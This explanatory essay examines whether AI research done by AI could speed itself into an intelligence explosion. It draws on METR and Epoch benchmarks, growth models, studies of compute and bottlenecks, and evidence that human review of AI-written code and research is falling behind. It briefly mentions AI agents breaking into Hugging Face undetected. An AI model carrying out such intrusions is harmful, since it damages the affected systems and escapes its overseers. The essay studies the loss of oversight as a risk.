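Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. Most of the tasks involve no other people or agents, few penalize mistakes, and all must have answers that a program can score. He also considers METR's sample of human testers small and biased. METR accepts much of the criticism of the tasks and has found that agents do worse on messier ones. It also says that the times it reports for humans are probably too long, because the testers lack the background knowledge of someone already working on a project.

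If the human time recorded for every task were ten times too long, every horizon would be ten times too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. Criticism of the human times therefore weakens claims about what a model can do today more than claims about how fast it is improving. A similar pattern appears across fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found comparable growth outside software, but the horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

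Naam's objection is more serious because it also concerns growth. Using data released by Google and OpenAI, he estimates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply.

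OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks look better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. These figures and Naam's can both be right if agents became much better at long tasks but still failed too often at short ones to reach an 80% success rate. Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

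### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks become too easy within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so no single test can follow progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by linking tests that cover different periods. As Epoch AI explains, a model counts as more capable if it scores well on difficult tests, and a test counts as more difficult if capable models score poorly on it. The statistical model estimates both at once, using a curve of the form

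score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *k* is how sharply scores rise with capability. When *C* equals *D*, the model scores 50%.

GPT-4 scores about 126 on this scale, o1 about 142 and GPT-5 150. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though it warns that the estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. This acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a nearly straight line since the first of these came out in September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way.

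The size of a point on the index depends on the statistical model, so the straight line does not mean that capability grows by a fixed amount in any everyday sense. *General capability*, an August 2026 essay, compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same improvement as going from 115 to 130. Naam reports that about five points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling about every 130 days, so linear growth in the index and exponential growth in the horizon can describe the same progress.

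Epoch AI also tested which curves best predicted results it had held back. On three of four measures, including the ECI and METR's horizon, two straight lines with different slopes did best. They beat a hyperbolic curve, which keeps getting steeper, as progress would under runaway feedback. This favours a single increase in speed over continuing acceleration, at least in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

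The gains could still be accelerating mildly. If the yearly gain grew by a tenth each year, from 14 points to 15.4, the total after two years would be 29.4 points instead of 28. That 1.4-point difference is too small to detect when the uncertainty for one model, Gemini 3 Pro, covers about seven points.

The trends also come from a period when people directed most of the research and companies spent rapidly growing sums on compute. The trend could flatten if compute grew more slowly, or steepen if AI took over more of the research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic found that the company's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with AI responsible for most of the increase by October 2026. Naam replies that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching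 up with its rivals. Past trends alone can't show whether a faster period is beginning.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

Scores on some individual tests have risen far more abruptly than the index. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September. Astra scored 99.9% with extra software that OpenAI had designed to manage its memory, but the 63% is the figure comparable with the other models' scores. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's hardest mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, though Epoch had corrected the problems and removed some in between.

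The S-shaped curve behind the ECI shows how this can happen without a jump in capability. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 nano an index value of 138.8 and a score of 8% on an easier set of FrontierMath problems, while GPT-5 mini has 142.0 and 19%. Each extra point of capability therefore multiplied the odds of success by about 1.37, which corresponds to *k* = 0.315. Now take a test that is equally steep, on which the best model starts at 1%, and let capability rise by 14 points a year:

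| Months | Capability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 1% |
| 6 | 147 | 8% |
| 12 | 154 | 45% |
| 18 | 161 | 88% |
| 24 | 168 | 99% |

Capability rises by seven points in every row, but the test score rises by 80 percentage points in the middle year and only 18 in the other twelve months combined. People who ignored the test while models were failing it would think AI had suddenly mastered the subject.

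The rise on FrontierMath Tier 4 fits this explanation fairly well. At Epoch's average rate, capability rises about 16 points in fourteen months. For the score to go from 5% to 97.6% in that time, each point must multiply the odds by 1.5, which is not far from 1.37. ARC-AGI-3 fits less well, because if capability rose at the average rate, each point must have multiplied the odds by about 2.5. Either the test is unusually all-or-nothing, or developers improved their models at this kind of puzzle much faster than at most other tasks.

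A jump in what AI can do may be real even if the underlying progress is smooth. Suppose a project has 20 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A system that is 90% reliable at each step completes the project 12% of the time, while one that is 99% reliable completes it 82% of the time. Someone who cares only about finished projects would see AI go from useless to useful, and could hardly have predicted this from the average test score.

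### Jumps in other technologies

Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology to help judge how likely one is in AI. For measures such as ship size, the researchers worked out the previous rate of progress and how many years the latest advance would have taken at that rate. If the record length for a bridge had been rising by a metre a year and the next record was 120 metres longer than expected, the jump would be worth 120 years of progress. According to Discover magazine, the group calls a jump worth more than 10 years a moderate discontinuity and one worth more than 100 years a large one.

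*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 37 trends. Ten events clearly caused large discontinuities in at least one of them, and another five caused moderate ones. These events include the first nuclear weapons and the discovery of materials that carry electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than before. AI Impacts found that travel across the Atlantic had at least seven jumps worth more than ten years of progress, two of them worth more than a century.

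These numbers can't be turned directly into odds of a large jump in AI. The researchers chose trends they thought might contain large jumps, so AI Impacts (2015) treats the rate of such jumps as a loose upper limit for similar technologies. But none of those technologies could take over the research that improved it, which is the reason people give for expecting AI to be different. Large jumps have been unusual but have happened, including in technologies of great military importance.

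It also shows that the size of a jump depends heavily on what is measured. Nuclear weapons increased explosive power for a given weight by as much as about 6,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, according to Discover. The researchers found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, because the first bombs were so expensive. Penicillin was one of the most important drugs ever discovered, but AI Impacts found that it didn't put the decline in American syphilis deaths even ten years ahead of the earlier trend. Doctors already had other treatments, and deaths were falling before penicillin.

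## Whether AI research done by AI would speed itself up

Unlike the technologies that AI Impacts studied, AI has begun to take over the research that improves it. Gains in capability could then help produce further gains, which is the argument's fourth premise. Such feedback is common. Faster chips, for example, help engineers design the next chips. An intelligence explosion requires feedback strong enough that AI progress keeps accelerating even if companies hire no more people and buy no more hardware.

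Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce as they get better at research, and the larger workforce then builds better systems. They focus on software because a company can put an improved model to work almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

### The growth model

The simplest model comes from the economics of innovation. *S* is the level of AI software, meaning roughly how much a fixed amount of computing power can achieve, and *R* is research effort:

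growth rate of *S* = *c* · *R*^*λ* · *S*^(−*β*)

The constant *c* sets the starting pace. *λ* measures how much extra researchers help. If *λ* is 0.7, doubling their number speeds up growth by only about 62%, because some of them duplicate one another's work. *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If *β* is 1, the same researchers make software grow half as fast each time it doubles. These diminishing returns are the first of four frictions that Chan and colleagues discuss. They have been severe in computer hardware, farming and drug development, where the same rate of progress has required more and more research.

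While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI did all of it on a fixed stock of hardware, *R* would grow in step with *S*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing *R* with *S* gives

growth rate of *S* ∝ *S*^(*λ* − *β*)

Growth accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, *r* = *λ*/*β*, which they call the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles the AI workforce, so the next doubling of software comes sooner, whereas it comes later if *r* is below 1.

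The table shows one case above 1 and one below 1. In both, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is Chan and colleagues' figure for the current pace of software progress.

| Doubling of software | Months if *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01 (*r* ≈ 1.4) | Months if *λ* = 0.7 and *β* = 1 (*r* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 10.3 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 15.7 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 23.8 |
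| All nine | 17 | 107 |

By the end, software in the first case is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start, and in the second at about a sixth of its original pace.

An *r* below 1 rules out lasting acceleration, but not a large burst of progress. If automation quickly multiplied research effort by 100 and *λ* were 0.7, the pace would rise about 25-fold at once. The nine doublings in the right-hand column would then take a little over four months instead of nine years. Progress would slow throughout those months, but they would still contain more than three years of progress at the old pace. Chan and colleagues leave this case out because they count only self-sustaining acceleration as a software-driven explosion, but it would be just as hard to keep up with. Such a burst does require experiments to keep pace with a workforce that has suddenly grown a hundredfold.

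### A tenfold speed-up in a year and a half

The middle column of the table is Chan and colleagues' own calculation. They took *λ* and *β* from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated *r* from past progress in three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 1.5 years.

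The estimates of *r* are very uncertain. Their 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values at which progress would fade. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess. Ho and Whitfill had to measure research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which misses anyone who contributed from a neighbouring field.

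Their average *λ* of 1.40 is also odd, because it means doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace. Other versions of the model don't allow *λ* to exceed 1. Lowering it to 1 while keeping *r* the same delays the tenfold speed-up from 17 months to about 23. Starting from a slower pace, with software efficiency tripling each year, delays it to about 29 months. These changes delay the speed-up by a year or less, but an *r* below 1 would prevent the acceleration altogether.

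The data also come from years when companies were rapidly adding compute. Some apparent software progress may have depended on that growth, in which case *r* would be lower on fixed hardware. Other omissions could raise *r*. Most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better tools, and an outstanding AI researcher might be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

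Economists have tested models like this mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, but this one has to describe growth many times faster. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

### Compute and data

The second friction is that AI researchers need compute for experiments and data for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

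A million AI researchers sharing today's chips would each have very little compute for experiments. How much this matters depends on how large the experiments have to be. If a method's value shows up only at nearly full scale, experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, and the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not then produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient software doesn't remove this problem, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs by the same proportion. But researchers already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and better prediction methods could make this more common.

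Some inventions help much more at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues report one estimate that improvements in training methods raised efficiency 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. They use an extreme case to show how better software could stop helping without more compute. In it, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of software quality and compute. With compute fixed at 100, raising software quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, and raising it further adds nothing. They also suggest, more hopefully, that researchers may have invented methods that suit large scale because their companies kept scaling up, and might find other methods if hardware stopped growing.

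Compute can also grow, because better AI brings in revenue that companies can spend on more chips. This feedback loop is slower than the software one and depends more on people outside the AI companies. For example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Training text is another limited resource. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of AI progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly avoided the problem by having models generate attempts and learn from the ones that pass a check. Much AI research also gives quick feedback, so an AI trained this way could get very good at improving AI while remaining much weaker in fields such as biology, where feedback is slow and expensive.

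The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* summarises Anthropic's own description of full self-improvement as a world in which compute, one of these limits, is the only limit on the pace of progress.

### Tasks that stay slow

The third friction is work that AI can't yet do. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90% of the work instantaneous but doesn't speed up the other 10%. The project would then take 10 days, so AI can't make it more than ten times as fast, however good it gets at its share. If AI instead made that 90% ten times as fast, the project would take 19 days, which is about five times as fast.

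Automating more of the work raises the limit on the speedup, which reaches a hundredfold when 99% is automated. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough could produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks.

The tenfold limit also assumes that doing more of one task can never make up for doing less of another. In practice it sometimes can, for instance when a team with poor judgement about which experiment to run simply runs them all. Tadepalli's model includes a number, *σ*, for how well tasks can replace one another in this way. If AI can do a share *α* of the tasks and has unlimited compute, research can speed up by at most

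(1 − *α*)^(−1/(1 − *σ*))

With *α* at 0.9 and *σ* at 0, this gives the tenfold limit. With *σ* at 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the limit is about 370-fold. He took that value from an Epoch AI model of automation and considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible. The familiar bottleneck arithmetic is therefore correct only for work whose parts must all be done in fixed proportions, and nobody has good measurements of how closely AI research fits that description.

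### Training runs and infinite growth

The fourth friction is that some processes take time. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If a new generation now takes nine months of research and three of training, instant research would make the cycle only four times as fast. Developers could work around this by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same level in less time. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either approach can help.

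The simple growth model ignores such delays, which leads to an impossible result. Whenever *r* is above 1, the model predicts that software will become infinitely good on a definite date, about 19 months after full automation with the figures in the table. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects this and treats it as a sign that the model must stop working before that date.

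Ord traces the infinity to the generation time, which is the time taken to go once around the loop. If the first generation took six months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into a year. If no generation could take less than three months, only three would fit, and capability would stay finite however much each one added. Ord expects that faster-than-exponential growth would probably end once developers could no longer shorten the cycle.

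He also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite. A quantity that is squared every year goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. Many recent models can't represent this kind of growth, because their equations allow only growth that is exponential or slower, or that becomes infinite. So even if software can't become infinitely good, progress could still be too fast to follow.

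### First-year students and Alec Radford

Ord points out that the usual models measure how efficiently AI can do research rather than how intelligent it is, so they describe an "efficiency explosion". Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, builds his model around this problem. The standard equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and Tadepalli finds that implausible.

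In his model, research consists of many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, AI has to spread the same compute over more tasks, so each one gets less. An explosion therefore requires two versions of *r* to exceed 1, one for efficiency and one for capability.

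He estimates the first at 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. AI's efficiency at fixed tasks has been rising about 2.5-fold a year and the number of research staff about 2.4-fold, and *r* is the logarithm of the efficiency growth factor divided by the logarithm of the staff growth factor. If staff had grown 2.6-fold a year, *r* would have been 0.96, below the threshold.

His estimate for capability is 3.45. He combined the growth in METR's time horizons with the lengths of 96 of METR's tasks, and found that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The estimate assumes that AI research resembles METR's tasks, which a program can score. A program can't score the choice of a research question in the same way, so the work left for people may shrink more slowly than he estimates.

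Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of values from ranges consistent with published data. Both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, and his model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the combinations. Measuring it properly would also reduce the uncertainty more than measuring any other input, since existing estimates of how fast it is improving differ about tenfold.

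### How strong the loop is now

Full automation hasn't happened, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partly automated loop already sustains itself. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which on past trends rises about seven points when software efficiency triples. If *r* is 1, research effort has to triple each time for software efficiency to keep tripling. The loop therefore sustains itself if those seven points make research about three times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

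The actual effect seems smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was still in doubt. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues also think the staff's estimate was very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling would be only about 4% per point.

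This result is uncertain, partly because the threshold depends on *r*. If *r* were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would be about 8% per point, and a true fourfold gain would just pass it. This comparison is rough because the two papers measure research effort differently. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and recent points have probably been worth more than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be strengthening, and they don't rule out that it could become self-sustaining soon.

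They also describe how an acceleration could begin and then stall. If training depends on two processes that cost the same, and AI keeps improving one of them until it costs almost nothing, the total cost halves and then stops falling. AI probably helps most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and some of these can bring only limited gains. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

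Even a lasting acceleration could be narrow. AI might improve rapidly at mathematics, programming and making AI more efficient while the rest of the economy changed much more slowly. This would lead to sudden power only if those skills were enough to gain it or could soon be extended to other work.

### Measurements from inside the companies

Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. "Leads" means that the model does the work itself and people supervise it only in broad terms. According to Tadepalli, the company built the index behind these figures by dividing its research on models into 378 kinds of task, weighting each by the staff time spent on it, and rating how far AI had automated it. Outsiders can't check the ratings, because Anthropic's own models made them and the company published only the totals.

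AI can also do a large share of the work without making research much faster. If the 26% that Claude leads had taken no time and nothing else had changed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast.

Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times what it had observed, in a passage quoted by Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Redwood's writer thinks this is far too pessimistic and guesses that making researchers five times as fast would be enough. If progress rises as a power of researchers' speed, a fourfold gain would make progress about 1.8 times as fast by the writer's guess and 1.3 times by Anthropic's estimate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, likewise concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for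 a large acceleration.

METR's later investigation suggests a larger effect. It found that Anthropic's version of the capabilities index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before. According to a summary by Globaia, METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026. Most of the benefit came from AI helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

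Naam is sceptical of this evidence. He argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and when he recalculated the index score of its model Mythos Preview to match public scores, he got a less impressive result. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post about that model's jump in capability, reports his calculation but doubts some of it, because at least one score in his graph doesn't match the published one. The post offers another explanation for the jump. Mythos Preview may simply be larger than earlier Claude models, in which case progress could slow again once compute returned to its trend. However, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of Anthropic's overall speed-up.

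Doubling the pace of research would be remarkable, but it is far from fitting years of progress into months, and METR measured the doubling only on well-specified tasks. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. According to the report, existing benchmarks and other evidence are insufficient for forecasting one.

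### Two rejected papers

Most tests of AI research ask an agent to improve a number, such as the speed of a training program, and agents now often beat people at this. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a scientist's job. The researchers found two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave the main question of each to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credits for experiments and full access to the web. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as if for the conference.

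The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, found no effect, and presented this as a substantial finding.

Kirgis and colleagues identified several reasons for the failures. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could see how much was left. They also asked other AI systems to review their drafts, but dozens of rounds of review never produced an acceptance. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments.

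One project, repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the first agent's software probably did not cause the failures.

Two projects are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, expect AI to change the world slowly, though they did not review the papers. Developers have since released stronger models. Still, these failures fit poorly with Tadepalli's finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, because running a thousand cheaper copies of these agents would probably have produced many more weak papers.

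Other evidence suggests that AI's judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared decisions that arise during AI research, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. But these were single decisions, whereas the agents in the two projects failed mainly by not noticing, over several days, that a whole approach wasn't working.

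### What researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from companies, universities and non-profits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, although 16 interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth.

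Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Company researchers said they had watched similar objections fail every couple of years. Sceptics replied that AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate because they depend on investors.

Researchers named compute as a limit in 11 interviews, more than any other, and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. Two others thought producing ideas was easy and the bottleneck was telling good ones from bad.

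The interviews took place in August and September 2025, so they predate most of the evidence above. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted were probably more interested in the subject than most. The results are a better guide to researchers' reasons than to how many hold each view.

Forecasts vary widely, partly because they concern different events. In a small METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that by 2029 effective compute, which combines hardware and software gains, would be growing three times as fast. The median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic and one of Chan's coauthors, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. These forecasts could all be reasonable, because an AI could do every step of the research and still spend most of its time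 waiting for experiments and training runs.

Chan and colleagues note that if METR's recent trend continued, by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects that last several months. This assumes that growing skill at tasks with clear answers will extend to choosing questions and abandoning failed approaches. People who expect rapid acceleration also tend to assume that small experiments can replace large ones, while those who doubt it expect experiments to need ever more compute.

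Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could test the assumption about experiments by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Varying human labour would be expensive, so they suggest varying AI labour instead. If teams with many more AI researchers but no extra compute made much faster progress, compute would be less of a bottleneck than sceptics think.

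## Whether people can check and understand in time

The argument's last premise is that people cannot check or understand an AI's results in time. Keeping up with an AI could mean any of four things:

- noticing that it has done something
- verifying that the result is correct or safe
- understanding the result well enough to say why it works and use the reason elsewhere
- responding, for example by using the result, defending against it or stopping the AI

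People can sometimes check a result in time without understanding it in time. They verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day but are still working to understand it, and the Clay Mathematics Institute will take at least two years to decide whether to award its prize.

People may not notice a new AI capability in time, even though companies announce their successes. In July 2026, investigators did not work out how AI agents had broken into Hugging Face until the attack was over.

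People don't always need to understand a danger to respond to it. In 1377, the port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began isolating travellers to keep out plague, about five centuries before anyone identified the bacterium that causes it.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky says he would expect Garry Kasparov to win a chess game even though he couldn't guess Kasparov's moves. He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns but expects to arrive, because he knows his friend wants to get him there and can find the way.

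This state of mind is called Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write a story about a person with greatly amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains why, using Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Kasparov. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves.

*Vingean uncertainty* describes an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. At each turn, someone estimates the probability of every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. That person's prediction for the next move is the same for both players, but they should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A strange move by Deep Blue is probably better than it looks, while one by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Someone reviewing an AI's work has a harder task, because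 a strange step could be a mistake or could be better than it looks.

Whether people can predict a machine's moves depends on how much time they have. A reader on Arbital argues that a person could do Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict its moves exactly. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search.

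People probably couldn't list a superintelligence's inventions or tactics in advance, so defences built around such a list would have gaps. But people could still limit what it was able to do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't foresee what a strong chess program will do on the board but knows that it won't knock the board over. Such limits are much harder to be sure of when an agent has money and internet access.

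A much stronger player doesn't always win. Smerdon beat the chess engine Komodo when it started without a knight. Yudkowsky's prediction that Kasparov will win also depends on knowing that Kasparov wants to. If people don't know what an AI is trying to do, they may be unable to predict even the outcome.

### How a backlog forms

People can also fall behind on results they could easily understand. Suppose an AI produces 20 results a day and reviewers can check 12. The backlog grows by 8 a day. If the AI speeds up to 40 a day, the reviewers can still check only 12, so the backlog grows by 28 a day.

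| Results produced per day | Checked per day | Waiting after 30 days | Time to clear them with no new arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 0 | none |
| 20 | 12 | 240 | 20 days |
| 40 | 12 | 840 | 70 days |

A manager could stop the queue from growing by 20 results a day by hiring two thirds more reviewers, having the current reviewers spend 40% less time on each result, or letting 40% of the results through unchecked. Any of these would keep the queue short, so a manager who watched only the queue might not notice if the checking got worse.

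In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield expect AI to produce more work than people can oversee long before it produces work that experts can't understand. If they are right, people could lose track of AI research even without a superintelligence.

### Review at one software company

The best evidence on whether people can check AI's work as fast as it is produced comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the main version.

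The study covered 802 developers. By April 2026, active developers were making 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The company kept up partly by having people do more reviews, but mostly by moving review to automated tools. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

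For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. Given these shares, the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, and the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. People were therefore reviewing and commenting on more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed had risen about ninefold.

Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and they were no more likely than before to undo a change later. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people would have caught, or much of the human review had added little. But the merge rate is a poor measure of quality once the standard for merging has changed. As He and colleagues warn, these measures also miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

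Review also helps developers learn how their program works, and the study did not measure how well they still understood it. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, suggests that fewer people are learning this way. It found that 79% of merged pull requests made by people working with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little stake in the existing code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

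The same thing may be happening inside the leading AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

### From writing code to releasing it

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. AI tools increased the number of times developers saved a set of code changes by as much as 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by only 30%.

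Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks at later stages, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human work at the next stage. For example, if code and human effort count equally and human effort stays fixed, this elasticity implies that doubling the code raises final output by about 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

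These results suggest that slow human stages kept much of the extra code from reaching users, although developers may never have intended to release some of it. The study did not measure how carefully anyone checked the code, so it doesn't show that review kept up. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four marketplaces studied. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet.

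### Bun: half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release Claude model to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. Sumner says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the original had 535,496 lines. Under his supervision, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once and finished in 11 days. He thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

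Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so his account is not independent. But the new version is in use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

The translation added more than a million lines. At 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful review, one person would need 2,500 hours to read them. If Sumner had read day and night for the 11 days, he would have covered about a tenth. He read part of the code, watched for recurring mistakes and had at least two other copies of Claude look for faults in each change. He relied most on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks on each of the three main operating systems.

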